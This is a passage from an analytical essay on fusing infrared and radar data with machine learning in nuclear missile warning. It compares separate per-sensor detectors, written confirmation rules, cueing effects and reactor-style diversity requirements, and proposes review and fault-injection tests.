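Kamalov also had language models turn the attributions into written reports for doctors. Without special instructions, reports from open-weight models, which anyone can download, mentioned the missing tests in only 48 per cent of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88 per cent. The reports also stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction, just as a missile-warning report might state whether waiting for radar would change the verdict. These statements were right only 27 to 41 per cent of the time, but having a program check them against the prediction model raised this to 69 per cent for open-weight models and 99.9 per cent for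 a proprietary one.

When the language model wrote prose reports on complete records, it declared an available test absent in 3.0 per cent of them. It never made this error when it had to fill in a fixed template. A fixed display that takes the radar's status directly from the radar would therefore probably serve officers better than prose.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Attribution describes what a model does with its data. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes what the data themselves reveal. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) applies it to data from several modalities. It divides the information that two sources provide into four parts:

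- redundant information (R), which either source provides alone
- unique information (U_x and U_z), which only one source provides
- synergistic information (S), which appears only when someone has both.

If X is the infrared data, Z the radar data and Y the truth about whether there is an attack, the parts must satisfy

I(X; Y) = R + U_x

I(Z; Y) = R + U_z

I(X, Z; Y) = R + U_x + U_z + S

where I is mutual information, the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about Y. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the extremes with two letters. If both contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic. This seems to be exactly the distinction that Shapley values miss.

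There are three equations for four unknowns, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) notes, so researchers have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Under the original definition, two independent coin tosses share a full bit of redundant information about the pair of results, although neither toss reveals anything about the other. Several properties that researchers want are also incompatible with each other. Most of these conflicts arise only with three or more sources, so they are less serious for infrared and radar, but even with two sources, no existing definition has all the properties that can hold together.

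Redundancy does not measure independence either. Suppose half of all cases are attacks and each detector is right 95 per cent of the time. One popular definition, which *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* uses, gives these results in bits:

| | Redundant | Unique to either | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar channel copies the infrared verdict | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
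| The detectors' errors are conditionally independent | 0.71 | 0 | 0.17 |

The redundancy is the same whether the second detector is independent or a copy of the first, because this definition depends only on how each detector relates to the truth. The extra value of an independent second detector appears as synergy, and so does an alarm that neither sensor supports alone. An engineer who tried to protect dual phenomenology by demanding high redundancy and low synergy would therefore prefer the copy to the independent detector.

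*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) distinguishes between redundancy that comes from a correlation between the sources and redundancy that arises even when the sources are independent. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) gives an example in which the output is 1 only if two independent inputs are both 1, the same logic as a rule that reports a missile only when both sensors detect one. All the methods it considers give some redundancy for this example. Redundant information can therefore come from a fault the sensors share or from a pair of sensors that work properly.

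Estimating the parts is difficult too. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) estimates them for single events and compares the results with those of an older method. On the Kinetics-Sounds videos, redundancy was by far the largest part under both methods, but the estimates differed on which modality had more unique information. The older method gave 0.02 for one modality and 0.19 for the other, while the new one gave 0.11 and 0. The new method took 7 to 11 minutes per dataset, and the older one took between 28 minutes and 17 hours.

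The method also needs the right answer for each event, which an officer facing a live alarm does not have. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, adds that synergy generally cannot be recovered from labelled recordings of each modality and unlabelled pairs, only bounded. Missile warning has no labelled recordings of a real attack from either sensor.

Yang and colleagues start from three trained classifiers, one for each modality and one for both. Engineers with one trained classifier for infrared and another for radar could already give the officer two separate scores without any decomposition.

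### Separate readouts and raw data

Confirming an attack may therefore not require attribution. A system could record the raw data, run a separate detector on each sensor, and display both verdicts beside the fused score. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach to recorded driving data. It runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on every scene, then sorts each labelled object by whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it. A warning display could sort alarms in the same way, with another category for a missile that the radar cannot yet detect.

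The two verdicts should come from separately trained and tested detectors. Running the fused model without the infrared data is a weaker substitute. As *Lluna* (2026) explains, removing a modality from a fixed model measures how that model uses its data, not what a model retrained without that modality could do. A low radar score from the fused model might mean that the radar detected nothing or that joint training left the radar branch weak.

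People can use separate readouts within minutes, as NORAD's officers did in June 1980. But the sensors showed nothing at all that time, which is easy to interpret. A fused score of 0.96 would be harder to interpret if the radar showed nothing, especially if officers tend to trust the machine's verdict. Somebody would have to decide in advance that the fused score could not replace a missing confirmation.

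Raw data is much less useful to a commander who has only a few minutes. Staff at the sensor sites can interpret it because they work with it every day, and duty officers can telephone them. For everyone else, it is mainly useful in the investigation afterwards.

Attribution is more useful before deployment. Hasić and colleagues compare each input's attribution with the model's usual pattern and flag unusual ones for review. They planted shortcuts in their training data, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture that revealed the answer. At one setting, their method flagged every prediction that relied on a shortcut in the picture and 74 per cent of those that relied on one in the text, without flagging any normal inputs. The test groups had at most 15 inputs each, so these rates are rough. Engineers could use such a method to look for simulated attacks that a warning model recognises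 from a quirk in the infrared data. The method would probably miss a quirk that every simulated attack shared, because relying on it would then be the model's usual pattern.

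## Keeping separate detectors and combining only their decisions

The main reply to the case against a learned fusion model is that engineers can build a separate detector for each sensor if officers need a decision from each one. The military could then use machine learning on both infrared and radar data and still keep dual phenomenology, because no trained model would combine the two.

In the strongest version, one team trains an infrared detector on infrared recordings and another trains a radar detector on radar recordings. The teams share no labels, simulators or code. Each chooses its own threshold and has to reduce its own false alarms and missed detections without help from the other sensor. Each detector has its own display in the command centre, and a short written rule combines the verdicts:

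- If infrared alarms and the radar is out of service or cannot yet detect the missile, report an unconfirmed launch.
- If both alarm and their tracks match in place and time, report a confirmed launch.
- If one alarms and the other has searched the right place and found nothing, report a conflict.

The infrared detector can report an alarm, no alarm or an outage. The radar detector can report the same three things, or that a missile on the infrared track would still be below the radar's horizon. There are only 12 combinations, so officers can work out the result of each in advance, which nobody could do for a network with millions of weights.

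The design resembles what *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes as the simplest scenario, in which AI speeds up analysis at the satellite and radar sites before they report to NORAD. Hruby and Miller also consider using AI at NORAD to fuse the two data streams, which is closer to a learned fusion model.

### A false alarm under the written rule

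Suppose a satellite's infrared detector mistakes sunlight on high cloud for a launch from a missile field. After 30 seconds the detector raises an alarm, and its computer records the decision and the time. After two minutes it supplies a launch point and a direction. A program calculates that a missile on this path would rise above the radar's horizon in the eighth minute. Until then the radar display reads "cannot yet detect", and the rule gives the result "unconfirmed launch".

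By the ninth minute the radar has searched that part of the sky at its usual threshold and found nothing, so the rule reports a conflict. The commander can see which sensor alarmed and has no grounds for a high-confidence report. If the missile had been real, the radar detector would probably have alarmed too, and the rule would have compared the two tracks before confirming the launch. It would have confirmed only a launch, not an attack, because a harmless research rocket can set off both detectors.

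### Three ways to use the separate verdicts

Engineers could use the two verdicts alone or add a fused model in one of two roles.

| Design | What produces a confirmed alarm | Result for the sunlit cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Strict both-sensors rule | An alarm from each detector | Conflict |
| Fused model as adviser only | An alarm from each detector | Conflict, shown beside a high fused score |
| Fused model that either detector can block | A high fused score and no block | The radar detector blocks the alarm |

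An adviser could prompt staff to look again at a faint track, but it could never change a launch from unconfirmed to confirmed. Richter and Tom treat this advisory role as one sign that a two-sensor rule survives. In about 16 per cent of real attacks in the earlier worked example, the fused score would indicate an attack while the strict rule withheld confirmation. But once that example's rare sensor faults are included, at least one detector would also be silent in more than nine in ten of the adviser's false alarms. An officer who saw a high score and a silent radar could not tell whether the cause was a faint missile or a faulty satellite. Staff would therefore be most tempted to follow the adviser when a fault is most likely to have made its score wrong.

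A fused model that either detector can block, like the earlier summed score with a minimum for each sensor, recovers most of the lost detections, but only if the blocking threshold is lower than the alarm threshold. If the radar detector blocked everything below its own alarm threshold, the only alarms to pass would be those the strict rule already confirms. With a lower threshold, the display should not present "not blocked by radar" as "confirmed by radar". The system also has to withhold confirmation while the radar has no view, because otherwise it would treat the absence of a block as confirmation.

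BMW uses a related design in cars. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the BMW Personal Pilot L3 has a channel that uses fused data from all its sensors and separate channels for individual sensors. If the car's state violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel, the system switches to a safe fallback path. One faulty sensor therefore cannot force the fallback. Under the same rule, a warning system with only two sensor types would need both to agree before raising an alarm, so a faulty radar could block a real alarm.

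### Shared intelligence, simulators and pretrained models

Detectors built by separate teams can still learn the same mistake. Hruby and Miller expect engineers to fill gaps in launch data by modelling rocket combustion. Falcone and colleagues point out that simulated launches depend on intelligence about enemy missiles. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. If the infrared and radar teams relied on the same wrong estimate of that missile, both detectors could miss it.

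Both teams might also start from the same pretrained model, a network already trained on other data that engineers then adapt. A weakness in that network could end up in both detectors. Malicious code from a shared supplier could also end up in both. Falcone and colleagues discuss this route of attack for nuclear command systems in general.

To keep the radar and infrared detectors independent, their teams can use different suppliers, starting networks and simulators, and test each detector on missile types left out of its training. They could also train on different plausible estimates of an enemy missile's characteristics instead of agreeing on one. These measures would cost money and might reduce accuracy, since the radar team has few recordings and would benefit most from a pretrained model.

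It also cannot create a second source of knowledge about a missile that nobody has observed. If every intelligence agency has the same wrong estimate, both simulators will probably contain it. Adding a fused model, whether as an adviser or with the power to block, does not help, because it would learn from the same estimates. But a wrong estimate of an enemy missile would more often make both detectors miss an attack than make both report a false one. A harmless kind of rocket missing from both teams' examples would be the more serious gap for false alarms.

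### When infrared tells the radar where to look

Two separately trained detectors can become dependent while they are running. A satellite that detects a launch could send the radar a cue, a predicted position to search. This saves time because the radar can concentrate its energy on a small part of the sky. The radar's software might also lower its alarm threshold there, on the grounds that a missile is now more likely. We can calculate the effect using the earlier example, though its figures do not describe any existing radar.

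In that example each detector has a threshold of 3.09 and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 looks. Suppose both detectors look every ten seconds, and the radar lowers its threshold only when the infrared detector has raised an alarm.

| Radar threshold after an infrared alarm | Attacks that both detect | Confirmed false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 (unchanged) | 67% | 3 |
| 2.5 | 76% | 20 |
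| 2 | 80% | 72 |

The noise in the two sensors is still independent, but the radar is now more likely to give a false alarm when the infrared detector has given one, so their decisions are not conditionally independent. Testing the radar without cues would not reveal this. Raising the infrared threshold to compensate would make the system miss too many attacks. With the radar threshold at 2, the infrared threshold would have to rise to 3.92 to bring the false alarm rate back to three a year, and both detectors would then catch only 52 per cent of attacks.

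The fix is to let the cue aim the radar without changing the radar's detection threshold, and to calculate the radar's track from radar data alone. Aiming can still cause more false alarms, because it can make the radar look at the same place more often. If the radar takes ten looks instead of one, the chance of at least one false alarm there rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. The team would have to set the threshold to keep false alarms acceptably rare over the whole series of looks.

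If a target is too faint for the radar to find without a cue, the radar can confirm a satellite's detection but will probably not detect the target independently. The radar also needs time for uncued searching, which leaves less time for tracking what the satellites have reported. In the design that lets the radar block an infrared warning, engineers also have to keep the blocking threshold fixed, because if a cue could lower it, infrared data would weaken the radar's ability to stop an infrared error.

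### One crew reading both displays

People can also introduce dependence. An officer who has just seen an infrared alarm may interpret a doubtful radar track as a missile. If the same officer records both judgments, the second is not independent of the first, however carefully the engineers separated the detectors. Staff at a radar site learn what to expect even from a telephone call asking about a possible launch.

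Hruby and Miller note that some people trust AI too little, especially when it contradicts their experience. A fused adviser makes officers more likely to trust AI too much (automation bias), because they would see its score beside separate radar and infrared verdicts that might conflict.

Separate crews could each record a judgment before learning the other's. Russian practice is a partial model. According to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership, while a duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further. The operator's assessment is separate, but it is based on the same alarm rather than on a second sensor.

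Recording two judgments takes time, and the crews would still have similar training and hear the same news in a crisis. One commander eventually has to read both reports, and the written rule helps then because it defines in advance what a disagreement between them means.

### Lost time and missed detections

In the worked example, strict confirmation caught 67 per cent of attacks, while adding up the evidence caught 82 per cent. Strict confirmation also has to wait until the radar can see the missile. Hruby and Miller report that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led US Northern Command, wanted to gain speed by having people supervise nuclear missile detection instead of approving each step.

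The written rule reduces this drawback by requiring immediate reports of unconfirmed launches. Hruby and Miller suggest something similar when sensors have already observed preparations at the launch site. Analysts could send the warning before another sensor confirmed it, and leaders could change their options if confirmation failed. That would work if leaders had sent bombers, but not if they had launched ICBMs, which nobody can recall. Observed preparations are also weak evidence of an attack, because countries make them for tests and exercises.

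They also suggest that a system could keep dual phenomenology by using two types of sensor in space. This could shorten the wait, because a sensor in orbit need not be limited by the horizon as a ground radar is. But the two sensors would need to work on different physical principles, and they might share satellites, communication links or ground stations.

For some weapons, waiting may not produce confirmation. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less infrared radiation than ballistic missiles, which makes a two-sensor requirement hard to apply. They think China wants to detect such weapons mainly for air and missile defence. A strict rule for ballistic missile warning should therefore not automatically apply to every threat.

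### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, applied this idea to cars. Its chief executive argues in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (Shashua, 2018) that fusing sensors is good for comfort "but is bad for safety". Mobileye therefore built one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), each subsystem builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company tested them in separate fleets of cars. This design directly addresses modality dominance, because a subsystem that has to drive a car by itself cannot rely on the other.

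*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a mathematical argument for such a design. It considers three independently engineered subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A "miss" is a danger that a subsystem fails to recognise, and a "ghost" is a danger that does not exist. Let p be the highest probability of either mistake in any one subsystem. The paper assumes that, for any two subsystems,

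P(both make the same kind of mistake) ≤ c × P(first makes it) × P(second makes it)

where c is 1 if the joint rate can be no higher than independence predicts. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two are wrong, and there are three possible pairs. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp².

The paper's target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. Testing a complete system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. With c at 1, each subsystem can make about one mistake in 77,000 hours and the complete system will still meet the target, so according to the paper, about 100,000 examples would be enough to test each subsystem separately.

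The saving depends on c. If c were 100, each subsystem would have to make mistakes one-tenth as often. The paper does not measure c, but argues that the sensors fail in different ways: radar may react to irrelevant metal objects, cameras work less well in bad weather, and fog may make a camera miss an object but make a lidar detect one that isn't there. These are good reasons to expect a low c, but the earlier experiments with separately written programs found far more joint failures than independence predicted. At the paper's target rate, a given pair would make the same kind of mistake together about once in six billion hours, so testing could not confirm c directly.

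Mobileye later made a similar argument. Its *True Redundancy* page says that separate subsystems need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that fuses sensors early needs hundreds of millions. The company's 2020 article says early fusion needs millions of hours. Neither page reports how often the subsystems failed together. Mobileye also sells its camera-only technology for driver assistance, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep the subsystems separate.

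The mathematics is different for missile warning. When two detectors must agree, false alarms are bounded by cp², but missed detections can reach 2p because a miss by either detector prevents confirmation. Mobileye also wants redundancy so that a car can keep driving when one subsystem fails, whereas a warning system that strictly requires both sensors can't confirm an attack when one fails. And cars encounter real pedestrians and vehicles every day, while no warning detector has ever encountered a real nuclear attack. Mobileye's work shows that a company can build and test a complete detector for each channel, but not how independent two missile detectors would be.

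### The case for joint processing

Other developers of self-driving cars process data from different sensors together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder, a part of its model that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. One reason for this approach is speed. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI for *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

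Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that many specialised modules become impossible to maintain at scale, and that fewer, larger models make better use of data. It also argues that combined sensors give a view that no single sensor can match. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, given its long head start. Still, more than 200 million miles without a human driver is much stronger operating evidence than anything available for a learned missile-warning model.

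The evidence supports joint processing for driving, where a car has to identify many kinds of object and choose a path among them within a fraction of a second. A missile detector has a narrower task, and saving a few seconds of processing does not let the radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Waymo also has abundant recordings of all its sensors working together, which missile warning lacks.

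Waymo uses a separate AI-based system to check every path its fused driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and this system can stop a dangerous one. This resembles a fused warning model that a separate detector can block, but Waymo's system checks the planned path rather than the sensor data. According to the 2025 article, objects identified by the driving model help make such safety checks possible. If the check relied only on those objects, it could also go wrong when the fused model reported an object that wasn't there. A missile detector that can block the fused model should therefore base its decision on its own sensor data, not on the fused model's description of the event.

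### Diversity in reactor protection

Nuclear power regulators have long worried about backup systems failing together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is staff guidance on hidden design defects in the digital systems that control and protect reactors. Such defects can go undetected in ordinary testing until an unusual condition triggers them in several channels at once.

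The guidance lists three sources of vulnerability: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unknown dependencies, especially where systems are connected or share resources. In missile warning, for example, the two detectors might use the same written definition of an attack, start from the same pretrained model, or take their time from the same clock. A shared definition is easy to overlook, but two teams that never meet can make the same mistake if both work from one flawed specification.

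An applicant has to identify possible common-cause failures and show that the design prevents them, limits their effects or makes their risk insignificant. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse backup that does the same job, or a different job that deals with the failure, and the applicant must document why the same defect is unlikely to disable the backup. The control room also needs displays and manual controls independent of the digital system, unless the applicant can show that another approach is equally safe. These requirements support sending each missile-warning detector's verdict straight to its own display. If the radar and infrared verdicts reached officers only through the fusion computer, a fault there could change both, as the faults of 1979 and 1980 changed NORAD's data after it left the sensors.

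The NRC also requires its reviewers to consider connections between systems. If a reactor's shutdown signal can reach its destination only through ordinary control equipment, everything on that path belongs in the most important safety category. A fused model that officially only advised officers would deserve similar scrutiny if they could see the separate detectors' verdicts only through it. The guidance mentions hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, as a protection against unauthorised access. The same hardware could let the detectors send data to the fused model without receiving anything back.

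There is a published method for scoring diversity, but the NRC's guidance says that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification for a design. The guidance also says that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely common-cause failures are. Liu and Ma (2026), writing for the regulator, still list assessing these failures among the challenges of digital controls. Since a 2023 policy decision, applicants may also rely on a risk assessment instead of always adding a diverse automatic system. The precedent therefore supports asking for evidence of separation, but not assuming that two different designs are independent.

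The analogy with reactors is weakest on which kind of error is more dangerous. A reactor's protection system must act when it is needed, so engineers usually want a second system that can shut the reactor down if the first does nothing. An unnecessary shutdown is costly but usually safe. In nuclear warning, a second sensor is useful mainly because it can leave a false alarm unconfirmed. The NRC requires analysis of unwanted actions as well as missing ones, but a warning system's designers would have to give unwanted actions far more weight. Reactors also have no enemy designing the events their sensors must recognise, and their operators have to satisfy an outside regulator. No comparable public process exists for missile warning software.

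### What an outside reviewer could check

A reviewer with security clearance could still examine such a system. Outside review would not be new, since Congress's auditors published a report on NORAD's warning computers in 1981.

Each team's training records should list every recording, label source, simulator version, intelligence estimate and pretrained model it used. The reviewer could compare the two lists and trace any shared item to its origin. Comparing file names is not enough to find shared items, because two different simulators may take a missile's thrust from the same intelligence report. If the teams cannot remove a shared item, they should deliberately introduce an error into it and test both detectors.

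Each detector should also record its decision before any fusion. The entry should include the time, the score, the threshold in use, whether the sensor could have detected a missile, and any cue it had received. Human crews should record their judgments in the same way. The reviewer could then count joint errors, with cued and uncued radar detections in separate tables, and could check the log to see whether the radar's threshold fell after every infrared alarm.

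Finally, testers should deliberately make one channel wrong. They could feed the infrared detector a convincing false launch while giving the radar a recording of empty sky where it would have seen a real missile. The false launch should not change the radar verdict, and the system should report a conflict. Testers should then repeat the test with a false radar track, with a fused adviser giving a high score, and with a crew that does not know which channel is wrong.

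They should also corrupt both channels through a shared clock or data line. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a study of self-driving architectures, simulated faults in one channel and then in two, and collisions increased in several designs when both channels were faulty. A separate-detector system may well fail the same test, and the reviewer should ask whether officers have any other way to recognise the fault. All these tests must run on equipment with no connection to the live system, because in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's real screens.
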